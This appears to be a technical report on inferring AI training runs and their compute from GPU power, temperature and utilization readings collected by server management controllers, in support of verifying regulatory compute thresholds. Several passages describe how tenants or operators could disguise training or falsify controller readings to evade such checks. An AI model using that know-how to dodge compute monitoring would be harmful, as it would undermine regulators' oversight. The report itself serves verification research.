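# Inferring AI training workloads from out-of-band GPU power and utilization telemetry

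## The management controller and the question put to it

A small management computer inside an AI server collects readings from the server's graphics processors, without going through the operating system, of their power, temperature and how busy they are. These readings are called out-of-band GPU telemetry. Data center staff use them to keep machines cool and to find broken parts. People who study how governments could enforce rules on AI want to know whether the readings can also show that a machine is training an AI model, and how much computation the training has used.

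A server with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs is a standard building block of AI data centers. Its two CPUs run the operating system and send work to the GPUs; this part of the machine is called the host. The server also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a low-power chip with its own processor, memory, firmware and network port. The BMC runs on standby power, so it keeps working when the host is off or has crashed. A technician in another building can use it to restart the server, set the fan speeds or reinstall the software.

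The controller has its own wiring to the GPUs, and engineers call the data it collects this way out-of-band. Even if a customer encrypts the disks, locks the operating system and refuses every monitoring program the data center offers, the controller can still read each GPU's power draw and temperature. On recent boards it can also read utilization, the percentage of time in which at least one program was running on the GPU. It cannot access the program, the model, the data or the users' prompts. In-band monitoring, through a driver on the host, provides more detailed counters, but whoever controls the host also controls the driver.

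The machine's owner normally administers the controller. The owner's infrastructure staff hold the controller's passwords and keep its network port on a separate management network. A customer who rents the server gets access to some or all of the host, but not to the controller. An AI company that runs its own data centers has access to both.

### Training, inference and how to measure them

A language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeating a cycle, called a training step, many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). In the backward pass, the GPUs calculate how a small change to each weight would alter the prediction error. In the optimizer update, they change the weights accordingly. When thousands of GPUs share a run, they must exchange results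 before a step can finish. Inference is the use of a finished model to respond to users' requests, and it involves only forward passes, with the weights fixed.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage in training most large models, is hard to classify as training or inference because it involves both. The model generates many attempts at a task, which runs on the hardware as ordinary inference, and training steps then adjust the weights according to how well the attempts scored.

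Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. As a rule of thumb, the forward pass takes two operations per weight per token and the backward pass takes four, so training takes about six. A model with 400 billion weights that trains on 42 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4.2 × 10¹³), or roughly 10²⁶ FLOP.

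The controller's readings come in other units. Power, in watts, is the rate at which a GPU uses energy, and energy, in joules or kilowatt-hours, is the total used over time. An H100 running at its 700-watt limit uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours in an hour, and eight of them use about 12 megawatt-hours in 90 days. The shape of the power curve may indicate what kind of work the GPU is doing. Total energy is evidence of how much work it did, although the energy used per operation varies with the number format, the data and several other factors.

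### Compute thresholds in late 2026

The question of what a GPU is doing matters in practice because several laws impose duties on training above a stated amount of compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations to the federal government. It also began the process for a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws and bills, traces the high thresholds in later US bills back to the order.

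*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. (Utilization here means the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed, not the percent-busy figure that a controller reads.) That looks like an overestimate. At the H100's advertised peak of about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, 38,000 GPUs would be enough for the same duration and utilization. One eight-GPU server working at the same pace would need more than a thousand years, so a verifier checking for runs at this threshold has to combine readings from several thousand management controllers.

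Three US states still use the 10²⁶ threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). On a plain reading, hours in which GPUs only generate attempts for reinforcement learning count as training compute, though their power readings may look just like those of inference. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large developers must register by then, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law takes effect the same day, with many of its duties starting in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins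 interprets the three states' threshold definitions as materially identical in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The European Union sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30 to a proposed US federal threshold at the same level. He said it would burden smaller developers and that leading models are at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

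That figure is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic disclosed four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This is one company's account of its own models, and the largest of them may still exceed that threshold. But Kaplan can draw on the company's records, and a threshold of 10²⁶ probably misses some of the models that legislators had in mind. The projections cited in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, may also need revising.

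In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026), a poster on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to do harm. This worry is sound for satellite detection but weaker for monitoring inside known facilities. By the arithmetic above, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 3,800 H100s for 90 days, or some 470 servers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the reliable limit of satellite detection at about 10,000 H100s, or 10 megawatts, so such a run could take place in a building that no inspector knows about. Management controllers can help only inside known facilities, where Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a lower threshold does not by itself weaken the monitoring of individual chips, though it does raise the cost because more owners can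 break the rule.

SB 53 does not require developers to hand over GPU readings. Developers determine for themselves whether the law covers them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's design as trusting companies to write and disclose their own risk practices while giving government bodies the power to check the claims. The statute does require a yearly review of its definitions, with the first due by January 1, 2027. In that review, California's Department of Technology must consider, among other factors, whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under the law.

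### What the verification proposals need

Proposals for such checks are several years ahead of the law. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a Verifier, who checks that a developer follows the rules on training, and a Prover, the developer, who wants to show compliance. The Prover may want to break the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. In the proposed system, firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights. Inspectors later take a random sample of chips and match the snapshots against the developer's records of its training runs to establish whether each sampled chip took part in a forbidden run.

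That scheme does not use power readings, and they would matter less if it could be built today. But Shavit concedes that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features and that it may not be possible to add them. Measurements from outside the chip avoid this problem, but the observer has to infer from them what the chip is doing.

Heim and colleagues would give cloud companies two tasks. The first is workload classification, which means determining whether a job is training, fine-tuning, inference or not AI at all. The second is compute accounting, which means working out how many operations the job used. Billing records are already enough in most cases. Multiplying the number of chips a customer rents by their peak speed and the hours rented gives an upper limit on the operations any single job can have used, and very few customers come near 10²⁶. For those few, the company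 needs measurements that can distinguish a training run from an inference service of the same size. Heim and colleagues suggest power draw, network traffic, core utilization and memory traffic, and in 2024 they judged classification likely to be feasible for large jobs. They also warned that even a 5% error rate could be too high when a false alarm may be reported to a regulator.

For agreements between states, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want slightly different evidence, namely proof that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for a large training run. They doubt that power readings alone can prove this, because a state could make its training resemble inference by running it 20% slower, a slowdown they think it could tolerate. They propose that an inspector briefly review the code while recording the power draw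 of approved work, then monitor only the power to check that it stays close to that baseline.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of verification: external sensors, security features in the chips, network taps, whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work. The sensors would be used to detect declared work that runs slower than it should, power use beyond what that work needs, and physical patterns that do not fit it. They expect the sensors to have limited precision, sufficient only where a small fraction of undeclared compute is tolerable. Four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some form of off-chip measurement.

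Baker and colleagues envision sensors that are separate devices vetted by both sides. Tight error bars might require one sensor per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. The management controller is attractive mainly because the server already has one, but it belongs to the party under inspection.

Newer proposals also assume that workloads can be identified. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every GPU-hour by workload type (research, external inference, monitoring and so on), so that outsiders can check a promise to move compute away from work on capabilities. They argue that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Someone still has to check that the labels are true, and hardware readings might be one way to do that.

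### The tenant and the operator

How much a verifier can conclude from a reading depends on who is hiding the training. A tenant rents the hardware and controls the software on the host. Heim and colleagues note that tenants can insert pauses, mix in other computation or run the job more slowly, though this would probably reduce performance. Tenants normally cannot access the management controller, so the verifier, who may be the cloud company itself, gets genuine measurements of a workload that the tenant may have altered to disguise the training.

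The operator owns and runs the machines. It can reshape the workload in every way a tenant can, and it also administers the controller, its firmware and the network that carries the readings, so it could falsify the readings before they leave the building. This case is harder than the tenant's, and it matters more for the largest runs because frontier companies mostly train in their own data centers or those of close partners. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) similarly treat both the host and the GPU as potentially untrusted, and observe that current GPUs expose little telemetry that an outsider has grounds to trust.

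Against either adversary, a verifier has three things to find out: what kind of work is being done (training, inference or something unrelated to AI), how much of it there is, and how easily someone could disguise it. The amount matters both as a total and as a rate, since a developer can split a run among several cloud companies and stay under the threshold at each. The ease of disguise depends largely on how much the disguise slows the run. A developer determined to break a rule would probably accept a run that takes 20% longer. If the only disguise that works makes the run ten times slower, the readings meet most of the verifier's needs, even if they never identify a single training job.

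## How GPU readings reach the management controller

A sensor beside the GPU measures its power draw. The GPU's firmware averages the measurements, and one or two management controllers pass the result to a remote verifier. Each stage affects how recent the reading is, what period it covers and how large its error may be.

### From the sensor to the remote client

A GPU draws power through a few supply lines, each with either a resistor of very small, known resistance or a voltage regulator with its own current sensor. The voltage across the resistor is proportional to the current, so a monitoring chip can calculate the current and multiply it by the supply voltage to get the power. For example, a GPU drawing 700 watts at 48 volts takes about 14.6 amps, which produces 14.6 millivolts across a 0.001-ohm resistor. If the resistor's true value is 1% above its nominal value, every reading from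 that card will be 1% too high.

A small processor inside the GPU, separate from the cores that run customers' programs, reads the monitoring chip, averages the results and stores the latest figure. Programs on the host get this figure through NVML, NVIDIA's monitoring library. The management controller gets its figure over separate wiring, but that figure also comes from firmware on the GPU.

NVIDIA's older method for this exchange is the SMBus Post-Box Interface (SMBPBI). SMBus is a slow two-wire bus, closely related to I2C, that traditionally runs at 100,000 bits per second. The GPU has a few registers on the bus that work like a mailbox. The controller writes a command to one of them, with an operation code (such as the one for power) and arguments that select a sensor. The GPU's firmware carries out the command, puts the result in a data register and changes a status field. The controller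 keeps checking the status field until it shows the result is ready, then reads the data. AMI's *NVIDIA® GPGPU Accelerator Pack* (2024), a data sheet from a controller firmware company, lists SMBPBI over both I2C and PCIe, the much faster link that connects the GPU to the host's CPUs.

SMBPBI works only with NVIDIA's products, and other makers had their own interfaces, so cloud companies had to write new code for each board. Engineers from NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google drafted a common standard through the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, the draft by Blocker, Bodner and colleagues, combines several existing protocols.

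The Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP) carries messages between the addresses that the server's main controller assigns to every component at start-up. The messages have the same form whether they travel over SMBus, PCIe, USB or a serial line. The Platform Level Data Model (PLDM) defines what many of the messages contain. A GPU that follows PLDM describes its sensors, for example by reporting that sensor 10 measures temperature in degrees Celsius and belongs to GPU 1. The controller can then read the sensor without code written for that model of GPU.

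PLDM does not cover everything a GPU can report, so the draft also lets makers send their own messages over MCTP. NVIDIA uses this option. OpenBMC, an open-source project that writes firmware for management controllers, describes NVIDIA's message format as an extension of the OCP specification. In OpenBMC's code for NVIDIA GPUs, a power request consists of a header, a command number, one byte for the sensor and one byte for the averaging interval. The GPU replies with a single 32-bit number.

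With their headers, the request and reply total roughly 40 bytes, which take about 4 milliseconds to send on a 100-kilohertz SMBus. One bus could therefore carry about 250 readings a second, shared among all the GPUs and sensors connected to it. This is enough to read six sensors on each of eight GPUs about five times a second. Most controllers take only around one reading per second, probably because fan control and overheating alarms need nothing faster, rather than because the bus is too slow.

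An eight-GPU board normally has its own management controller, in addition to the one on the server's motherboard. Blocker and colleagues expect the board's controller to provide a comprehensive set of readings over a network connection, and to send the most urgent ones, such as power and temperature, over the direct wires as well. NVIDIA's *nsmd* documentation describes a program on the controller that finds the GPUs, collects their readings and publishes them on an internal message bus. A web server on the same controller reads them from the bus.

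In the last step, the controller makes its readings available through Redfish, the standard web interface for server management, which gives every sensor a web address. A client with an account on the controller sends an ordinary web request to that address and receives a short block of text. In May 2025 an NVIDIA engineer tested the new power sensor in OpenBMC's code on a GB200, a system that combines NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs with its own CPUs. The response gave a reading of 27.181 watts, the sensor's range and a status of "OK". It did not include the time of the measurement or the interval it covered, both of which a verifier would need.

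### Which readings are available

Manufacturers decide which readings to publish, and NVIDIA's choices differ between generations of its DGX servers. The H100 and H200 are Hopper GPUs, the generation before Blackwell. In the table below, the entries for DGX H100, B200 and GB200 come from *Redfish API*, NVIDIA's documentation for a program that manages data center power. Most DGX B300 entries come from that server's manual, *Redfish APIs Support*. The last column shows what engineers had added to OpenBMC's sensor code by January 2026.

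| Reading | DGX H100 and H200 | DGX B200 and GB200 | DGX B300 | OpenBMC sensor code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU power | Average | Current | Average and current | Current and peak |
| GPU energy | – | Running total | Probably as on B200 | Running total |
| GPU temperature | – | Yes | Probably as on B200 | Yes |
| GPU memory temperature | – | – | – | Yes |
| GPU voltage | – | – | – | Yes |
| GPU clock speed | – | – | – | Rated maximum only |
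| GPU utilization | – | – | – | – |
| GPU memory in use | – | – | – | – |
| Traffic on GPU links | – | – | – | – |
| Power of larger units | Whole server | Whole server; on GB200 also each processor module | Whole server and GPU board | – |

A dash means the document does not name the reading, but the server may still provide it. NVIDIA has a complete telemetry catalog and an out-of-band specification for its Hopper boards, but NVIDIA's *Collateral References* lists only their titles and partner-portal reference numbers. The two "probably" entries are based on NVIDIA's statement that the B300 uses the same per-GPU Redfish resource as the B200.

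Other server makers may offer less telemetry. Lenovo's *GET – GPU EnvironmentMetrics properties*, a reference page for the controller in some of its servers, describes a Redfish resource with the same name as NVIDIA's. Lenovo's version returns only the GPU's power, and only for NVIDIA GPUs in servers with AMD processors. A rule requiring every data center to provide "the controller's GPU telemetry" would therefore produce very different data at different sites.

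The gap matters because most experiments on recognizing workloads use NVML on the host. Researchers typically record power, temperature, how busy the cores and memory are, how much memory is in use, clock speeds and PCIe traffic. Of these, OpenBMC's published code supplies only power and temperature. It has no commands for reading utilization or current clock speed, and the clock figure it publishes is a fixed property of the GPU model (2,430 megahertz in the test). A classifier (a program that assigns telemetry to a class such as training or inference) that needs the full NVML set could not run on this feed. It would need retraining on fewer inputs, which would probably make it less accurate.

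NVIDIA's own controller firmware can request much more. A source file that NVIDIA (2023) released lists the commands that a controller can send to a GPU. They cover almost everything researchers record through NVML:

- power, peak power, energy, voltage and temperature
- the current speeds of the graphics and memory clocks, and the reasons for any slowdown
- utilization of the cores and of the memory, and the amount of memory in use
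- running totals of the time the GPU has been busy, and of the time that power or temperature limits have held it back

The same file has two commands for GPM metrics, a finer set of activity counters. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) lists what these counters measure through NVML on Hopper and later GPUs, including the share of the GPU's processing units in use, the mix of integer and floating-point instructions, tensor core activity, and traffic over PCIe and NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Tensor cores multiply matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in both training and inference. Their activity is much closer to a count of operations than power or utilization is.

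A controller could therefore, in principle, collect tensor-core activity without going through the host. But a command in a source file shows only that NVIDIA designed a way to request the data. The GPU may return an error saying the command is unsupported (the OCP draft defines a code for this), or the controller may collect the data and never publish it over Redfish. The draft's minimum requirements cover temperature, power, voltage regulators and overall health, but not utilization.

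Network cards might fill part of the gap. In October 2025 an NVIDIA engineer added counters to OpenBMC for the bytes sent and received by each port of NVIDIA's ConnectX network cards. GPUs in different servers exchange results through cards like these during every training step, so the counters could be very useful for recognizing a large run. The published test includes a single reading, which is zero, so it shows only that the counters exist.

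Redfish also lets administrators change a GPU's power limit. On a B200, they do this through the same resource that reports power, and NVIDIA's example allows a limit between 200 and 1,000 watts. NVIDIA's command list also includes power smoothing, which can keep a GPU's consumption above a set floor. Both settings can flatten a power curve without any change to the workload, so a verifier would need to record them along with the power readings, and the controller can read both.

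### Refresh rates and averaging

Blocker and colleagues require a GPU to support a reading from its power and temperature sensors every second. For performance counters, they ask only for an interval of "seconds". The example in the B300 manual gives a minimum reporting period of 1,000 and a maximum of 2,000, presumably in milliseconds, and the timestamps in its reports are in whole seconds. OpenBMC lets whoever configures the board choose the polling rate. One reading per second is a reasonable assumption for the equipment now in data centers, although a server may provide readings less often if its controller has many sensors to poll.

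*Out-of-band telemetry on Arm Neoverse based servers*, by El-Haj-Mahmoud and Lewis, describes a design for a faster feed, in which the chip stores a dense series of measurements and the controller forwards it as a file without processing the contents. The host and the controller can receive identical data, and the platform owner decides which measurements to withhold from the controller. The prototype ran on simulated hardware and concerned CPUs, so it shows that the standards can carry such data but not that any GPU server does.

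Two feeds with one reading per second can contain different information. NVIDIA describes the H100 server's reading as an average and the B200's as instantaneous. An average over the full second gives the right total but removes every shorter rise and fall. An instantaneous reading preserves the height of the swings but covers only a tiny part of each second, so the recorded highs and lows depend on when the controller took its sample. Neither can resolve a pattern that repeats more often than once every two seconds, which makes the roughly once-a-second cadence of a large training run hard to detect.

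The GPU's own sensor also has gaps. For their 2024 paper *Accurate and Convenient Energy Measurements for GPUs*, Zeyu Yang, Karel Adámek and Wesley Armour studied the power sensors in more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs. They ran loads that switched between high and low power and compared the sensors' readings with those of external meters. They found that the sensor on the A100 and the H100 updates every 100 milliseconds but measures power for only 25 of them.

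The error can be large for workloads whose power draw repeats at regular intervals. A program that repeatedly draws 700 watts for 25 milliseconds and then 200 watts for 75 milliseconds averages 325 watts. If each burst falls inside the sensor's measuring window, the GPU will report 700 watts, more than twice the true average. If the bursts always fall outside the window, it will report 200 watts, which is 38% too low. Yang and colleagues proposed corrections that reduced the error in measured energy by an average of 35% in their test cases.

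Few real programs stay in step with the sensor for long, so over hours or days the measured quarter should be a fair sample of the whole. The gap is therefore a bigger problem for recognizing the shape of a workload's power trace than for adding up its energy. A controller that reads one 25-millisecond window per second covers 2.5% of the running time, so two recordings of the same job could look rather different. Yang and colleagues took their readings on the host, before Blackwell servers were common. The controller's readings come from the same GPU firmware and probably have the same gaps on Hopper, but Blackwell's sensor may work differently.

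A running total of energy avoids some of these problems. The client reads the total twice, subtracts and divides by the time between the readings:

average power = (E₂ − E₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

If the energy total rises by 36,000 joules in 60 seconds, the GPU averaged 600 watts. If a poll is missed, the next reading still includes the energy used in the meantime. The method requires exact times for both readings. With timestamps in whole seconds, each may be off by up to a second, which is an error of a few percent over one minute but negligible over a day. If the firmware builds the total from the same 25-millisecond samples, the total has the same gaps.

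### Sensor error

The readings are less accurate than their precision suggests. The maximum values OpenBMC lists for its GB200 sensors imply that they report power in milliwatts and energy in millijoules. Yang and colleagues found that the actual error is about ±5% of the power drawn and varies from card to card. At 700 watts, a 5% error is 35 watts.

Random errors largely cancel out when a verifier adds up the readings of thousands of GPUs, but errors that many GPUs share do not. The Mission Control manual of NVIDIA (2025) hints at a shared error, or at least a shared difference, in its readings for a rack of 72 idle GB200 GPUs, four to a server. In all 12 of the servers whose readings it lists in full, the power readings for GPUs 0 and 3 are higher than those for GPUs 1 and 2, averaging about 169 watts compared with about 155, although all the GPUs have nearly the same temperature. The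 GPUs may really use different amounts of power depending on their position, or the sensors may include different parts of the circuit. Either way, a verifier who compared every GPU with one standard profile would find a 9% difference unrelated to the workload.

The baseline can also shift by much more than that. OpenBMC's test reading was 27 watts, while idle GPUs in the rack in NVIDIA's manual, which is the same type of system, drew 151 to 175 watts. The test machine may have been in a deeper idle state, perhaps with no driver loaded. A threshold such as "anything under 100 watts is idle" would therefore misclassify the idle GPUs in NVIDIA's rack as busy, so a verifier would have to record idle power separately for each configuration.

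### What the utilization counter counts

NVIDIA's driver reports utilization as the percentage of time the GPU was busy during a short sample period. The period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product. The reading doesn't depend on how much of the GPU a program uses. An H100 has 132 processing units, and a trivial program that keeps one of them busy with an endless loop produces a reading of 100% while the other 131 are idle.

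Ordinary AI work can produce nearly the same result. When a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights generates text for a single user on an H100, the GPU has to read all the weights from memory, about 16 gigabytes, for each token. Its memory can deliver about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it produces at most around 210 tokens per second. Each token takes two operations per weight, or 16 billion, so the GPU does about 3.4 × 10¹² operations per second, compared with a peak of about 10¹⁵. Utilization is close to 100% the whole time, although the GPU is doing about 0.3% of the arithmetic it could do.

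Utilization can also include time a GPU spends waiting. When many GPUs train a model together, each runs a communication program while it exchanges results with the others. If one GPU is late, the programs on the others keep running until it catches up, so those GPUs stay at 100% utilization while calculating almost nothing. The pauses between bursts of arithmetic that make training recognizable therefore tend not to appear in utilization readings.

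The memory utilization counter has the same weakness. It gives the percentage of time in which the GPU was reading or writing its memory, so 100% does not mean that the memory was running at full speed. NVIDIA's command list also includes running totals of busy time, from which a controller could calculate average utilization between any two polls without missing short bursts. These averages would still have the same weakness, because the totals also count time rather than operations.

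Low utilization is more useful to a verifier than high utilization. If genuine readings show that a GPU was busy 2% of the time over a month, it did at most 2% of the arithmetic it could have done. High utilization doesn't show how much arithmetic the GPU did, so the verifier also needs the power reading. A GPU that is 100% busy is probably doing little arithmetic if it draws a third of its power limit, and is more likely to be doing a lot if it draws close to the limit.

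### Three sources for a power figure

All the GPU power readings discussed so far depend on the GPU's own firmware. A verifier can check them against power measured at two other places in the server.

Voltage regulators and similar chips on the circuit boards convert the incoming supply to the voltages that the components need, and many also measure the current passing through them. Blocker and colleagues include regulator sensors in their minimum list for any GPU whose hardware has them. A regulator that supplies one GPU gives a reading for that GPU that does not depend on the GPU's firmware. A sensor further upstream gives a reading for the whole GPU board, including the switches that connect the GPUs and the losses in the regulators.

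The power supplies convert the building's alternating current to direct current and measure the power drawn by everything they feed. The B300 manual lists twelve for one server. Their total includes CPUs, memory, disks and fans, so it gives only an upper limit for the GPUs. In NVIDIA's example H100 server, eight GPUs at 700 watts each account for 5,600 of a maximum 10,200 watts. Of the other components, fans are the hardest to separate from GPU power, because they speed up as the GPUs get hotter.

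In the B300 manual's sample data, the component power readings add up to the reported totals to within one watt. The machine is idle, and its eight GPUs report between 63 and 66 watts each, or 513 in total. The other components of the GPU board use 222 watts, and the manual lists the whole board at 736. The CPUs, memory, fans and other parts of the server use another 1,444 watts, and the manual lists the whole server at 2,181.

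The near-perfect match is weak evidence that the GPUs report accurately, because the controller may well calculate the 222 watts by subtracting the GPUs' reports from the board's total. The sum would then come out right even if the reports were false. Checking them requires an independent estimate of what the other components use, such as measurements from a test machine under known loads. The verifier could then see whether the board's total minus the GPUs' reports is larger than that estimate. If all eight GPUs in the H100 example ran at full power and reported 10% too little, the discrepancy would be 560 watts. That should stand out on a GPU board whose other components use a few hundred watts, but a change in fan speed might conceal it in the total for the whole server.

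NVIDIA's documentation also gives reason to test these figures before relying on them. The B300 manual defines a reading for the server's total energy, but marks the definition "need to review" and gives a sample value of 2181.00, the same as the sample for total power. It also describes one field of the GPU's power-limit data as current power use, with 64 watts as the example. In the B200 documentation, a field with the same name holds 700 watts, which is the limit itself. Software that read this limit as current use would report an idle GPU as running at full power.

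On GB200 systems, the power supplies sit in shared shelves in the rack rather than in the servers. In the rack from NVIDIA's manual, eight shelves feed 18 servers and nine switch units, so the supplies' total covers 72 GPUs. A small job on one server would be lost in that total, but a training run that used the whole rack would show up clearly. The larger scale also helps a verifier, because falsifying the figures consistently would mean altering the GPUs, the boards and the shelves together. But these three sources are independent only until one controller or management program collects their readings. Whoever controls that collector could change all three figures at once, unless each sensor signs its own readings.

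## What training and inference look like in power, temperature and utilization

A GPU draws the most power when its tensor cores multiply matrices continuously, and much less when they wait for data. Training and inference run on the same cores, so a GPU can reach its power limit doing either. The two workloads' power curves differ because the cores wait at different times and for different reasons.

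Reading from the GPU's own memory is one reason the cores wait. Based on the figures in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), an H100 can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. With 16-bit weights, each byte read in a forward pass gives the cores one operation for every token the GPU is processing at once. The cores therefore spend most of their time waiting for memory when the GPU is processing far fewer than 300 tokens, and are busy almost continuously when it is processing thousands. The same reasoning applies to Blackwell, since the ratio for a B200 is about 280.

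### Inside a training step

The forward and backward passes handle thousands of tokens at once, which keeps power high. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded GPU power every tenth of a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs, mostly on servers with four GPUs. In these recordings, the forward pass appears as a short stretch of high power, and the backward pass as a longer, more uneven one. The backward pass takes longer because most layers need two matrix multiplications, compared with one in the forward pass.

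The optimizer update, by contrast, leaves the tensor cores almost idle. Adam, a widely used optimizer, stores two running averages for each weight, and updating one weight means moving roughly 30 bytes to and from memory for only a dozen or so operations. A GPU responsible for a billion weights can move the necessary 30 gigabytes in about 9 milliseconds, so the resulting dip in power is far too short for a management controller to detect.

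The longer waits come when the GPUs exchange results. Each GPU processes its own share of the batch, and all of them must average their gradients (the calculated effect of each weight on the error) before the weights can change. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024) reports power measurements from a server with eight A100s at Microsoft Azure. One training step of RoBERTa, a small language model, lasted about a second. Power dipped slightly between the forward and backward passes, then fell further at the end of the step, to 75% of the GPU's limit. The end-of-step low was 50% for GPT-NeoX and 20% for Flan-T5. On a 400-watt A100, those levels are 300, 200 and 80 watts, and 80 watts is no more than the GPU draws when idle.

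The depth of the dip depends largely on how much of the gradient exchange overlaps with computation. Engineers usually let the GPUs send one layer's gradients while still computing the next layer's. *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (2025) found that this overlap raises peak power, and it should also make the dips shallower or shorter. The type of model also affects the dip. Dense models use all their weights for every token, while mixture-of-experts models use only some of them. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), dense models spend well over half of each step computing, but mixture-of-experts runs can spend more than half of it communicating.

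In a large training run, the power draw of thousands of GPUs rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses this cycle to look for training in a building's total power. *EasyRider* (2026) puts the swing at 80–95% of a large cluster's load within a fraction of a second. Patel and colleagues found smaller swings in one of Azure's production training clusters, where the largest change within two seconds was 37.5% of the cluster's provisioned power. The figures use different baselines and time scales, but Azure's was measured directly on a working cluster and is probably the better guide to what slow readings can show.

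### Pauses, evaluations and fine-tuning

Some interruptions last much longer than a training step. A training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which it can restart after a failure. In the recordings by Wang and colleagues, computation largely stops during a save, and power drops to near the level of a GPU that has a program loaded but is doing no work. They saved every four steps by default, far more often than a real run would. EasyRider reports that checkpoints, restarts and faults interrupt work in large clusters every few minutes. Newer software can copy the weights to the host's memory within seconds and write them to disk in the background, which would shorten or hide the pause.

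In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) ran standard training benchmarks on servers with four H100s each. Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B began with about three minutes of loading before the regular power pattern appeared. The benchmark for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, regularly pauses training to test the model by making images. During these evaluations, the total power of 16 servers varied between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, or 750 to 3,000 watts per server. The evaluations are inference, so a verifier who labels each minute separately would label them correctly but miss that they are part of a training job.

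Fine-tuning repeats the same cycle of forward passes, backward passes and weight updates as training from scratch. One method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The backward pass then needs only one multiplication for each frozen layer, which reduces the total work from about six operations per weight per token to about four. But Wang and colleagues found broadly similar power levels for LoRA and full fine-tuning. A power reading is therefore unlikely to show which method a developer used, or whether the run was fine-tuning or training from scratch. The number of GPUs and the length of the run are better evidence.

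### Prefill, decode and batching

In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once. A prompt of a few thousand tokens keeps the tensor cores as busy as a training batch does, and Patel and colleagues found that power in this phase typically reached or exceeded the A100's limit. In decode, the model generates one token at a time for each request and the cores mostly wait for data from memory, so power is lower and steadier. *AIMeter* (2025) measured a nearly 90-watt difference in peak power between the two phases for a small Llama 2 model.

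A typical request has a short prefill and a long decode. Reasoning models make the decode even longer because they write out a chain of thought before the answer. *PowerSlider* (2026) reports that this chain is often 10 to 100 times as long as the answer.

Companies usually batch requests, because the GPU can then use each weight it reads for every request in progress. Batching raises power draw during decode. *The 1/W Law* (2026) cites measurements of an H100 that drew 300 watts with one request in progress and 600 watts with 128. The curve fitted to those measurements reaches the midpoint between the two power levels at about 18 requests. Wang and colleagues' fitted formula gives about 550 watts for an 8-billion-weight model on an H100 with 32 requests in progress. A busy serving GPU can therefore draw nearly as much power as a training GPU.

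Batching also smooths the power curve. Requests arrive at different times, so while one is in prefill, dozens of others are in decode, and their peaks rarely coincide. If the requests are independent, the fluctuation relative to total power shrinks roughly with the square root of their number. The power limit flattens the remaining fluctuation. When Vercellino and colleagues served Llama 3 70B on one server, power leveled off near 2.8 kilowatts at 25 prompts per second, and higher rates mostly lengthened waits. Power still dropped suddenly on occasion.

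Light traffic has the opposite effect. The GPU falls back to idle between requests, and Wang and colleagues found that sparse or bursty arrivals made the steepest one-second changes in power about twenty times larger. They also found that inference can produce a repeating power pattern. In their standard test, 32 requests started together and each produced exactly 512 tokens, so they finished together and a new group took their place, repeating the pattern. Answers to real users vary in length, which breaks up this pattern, but a batch job with fixed-length outputs could reproduce it.

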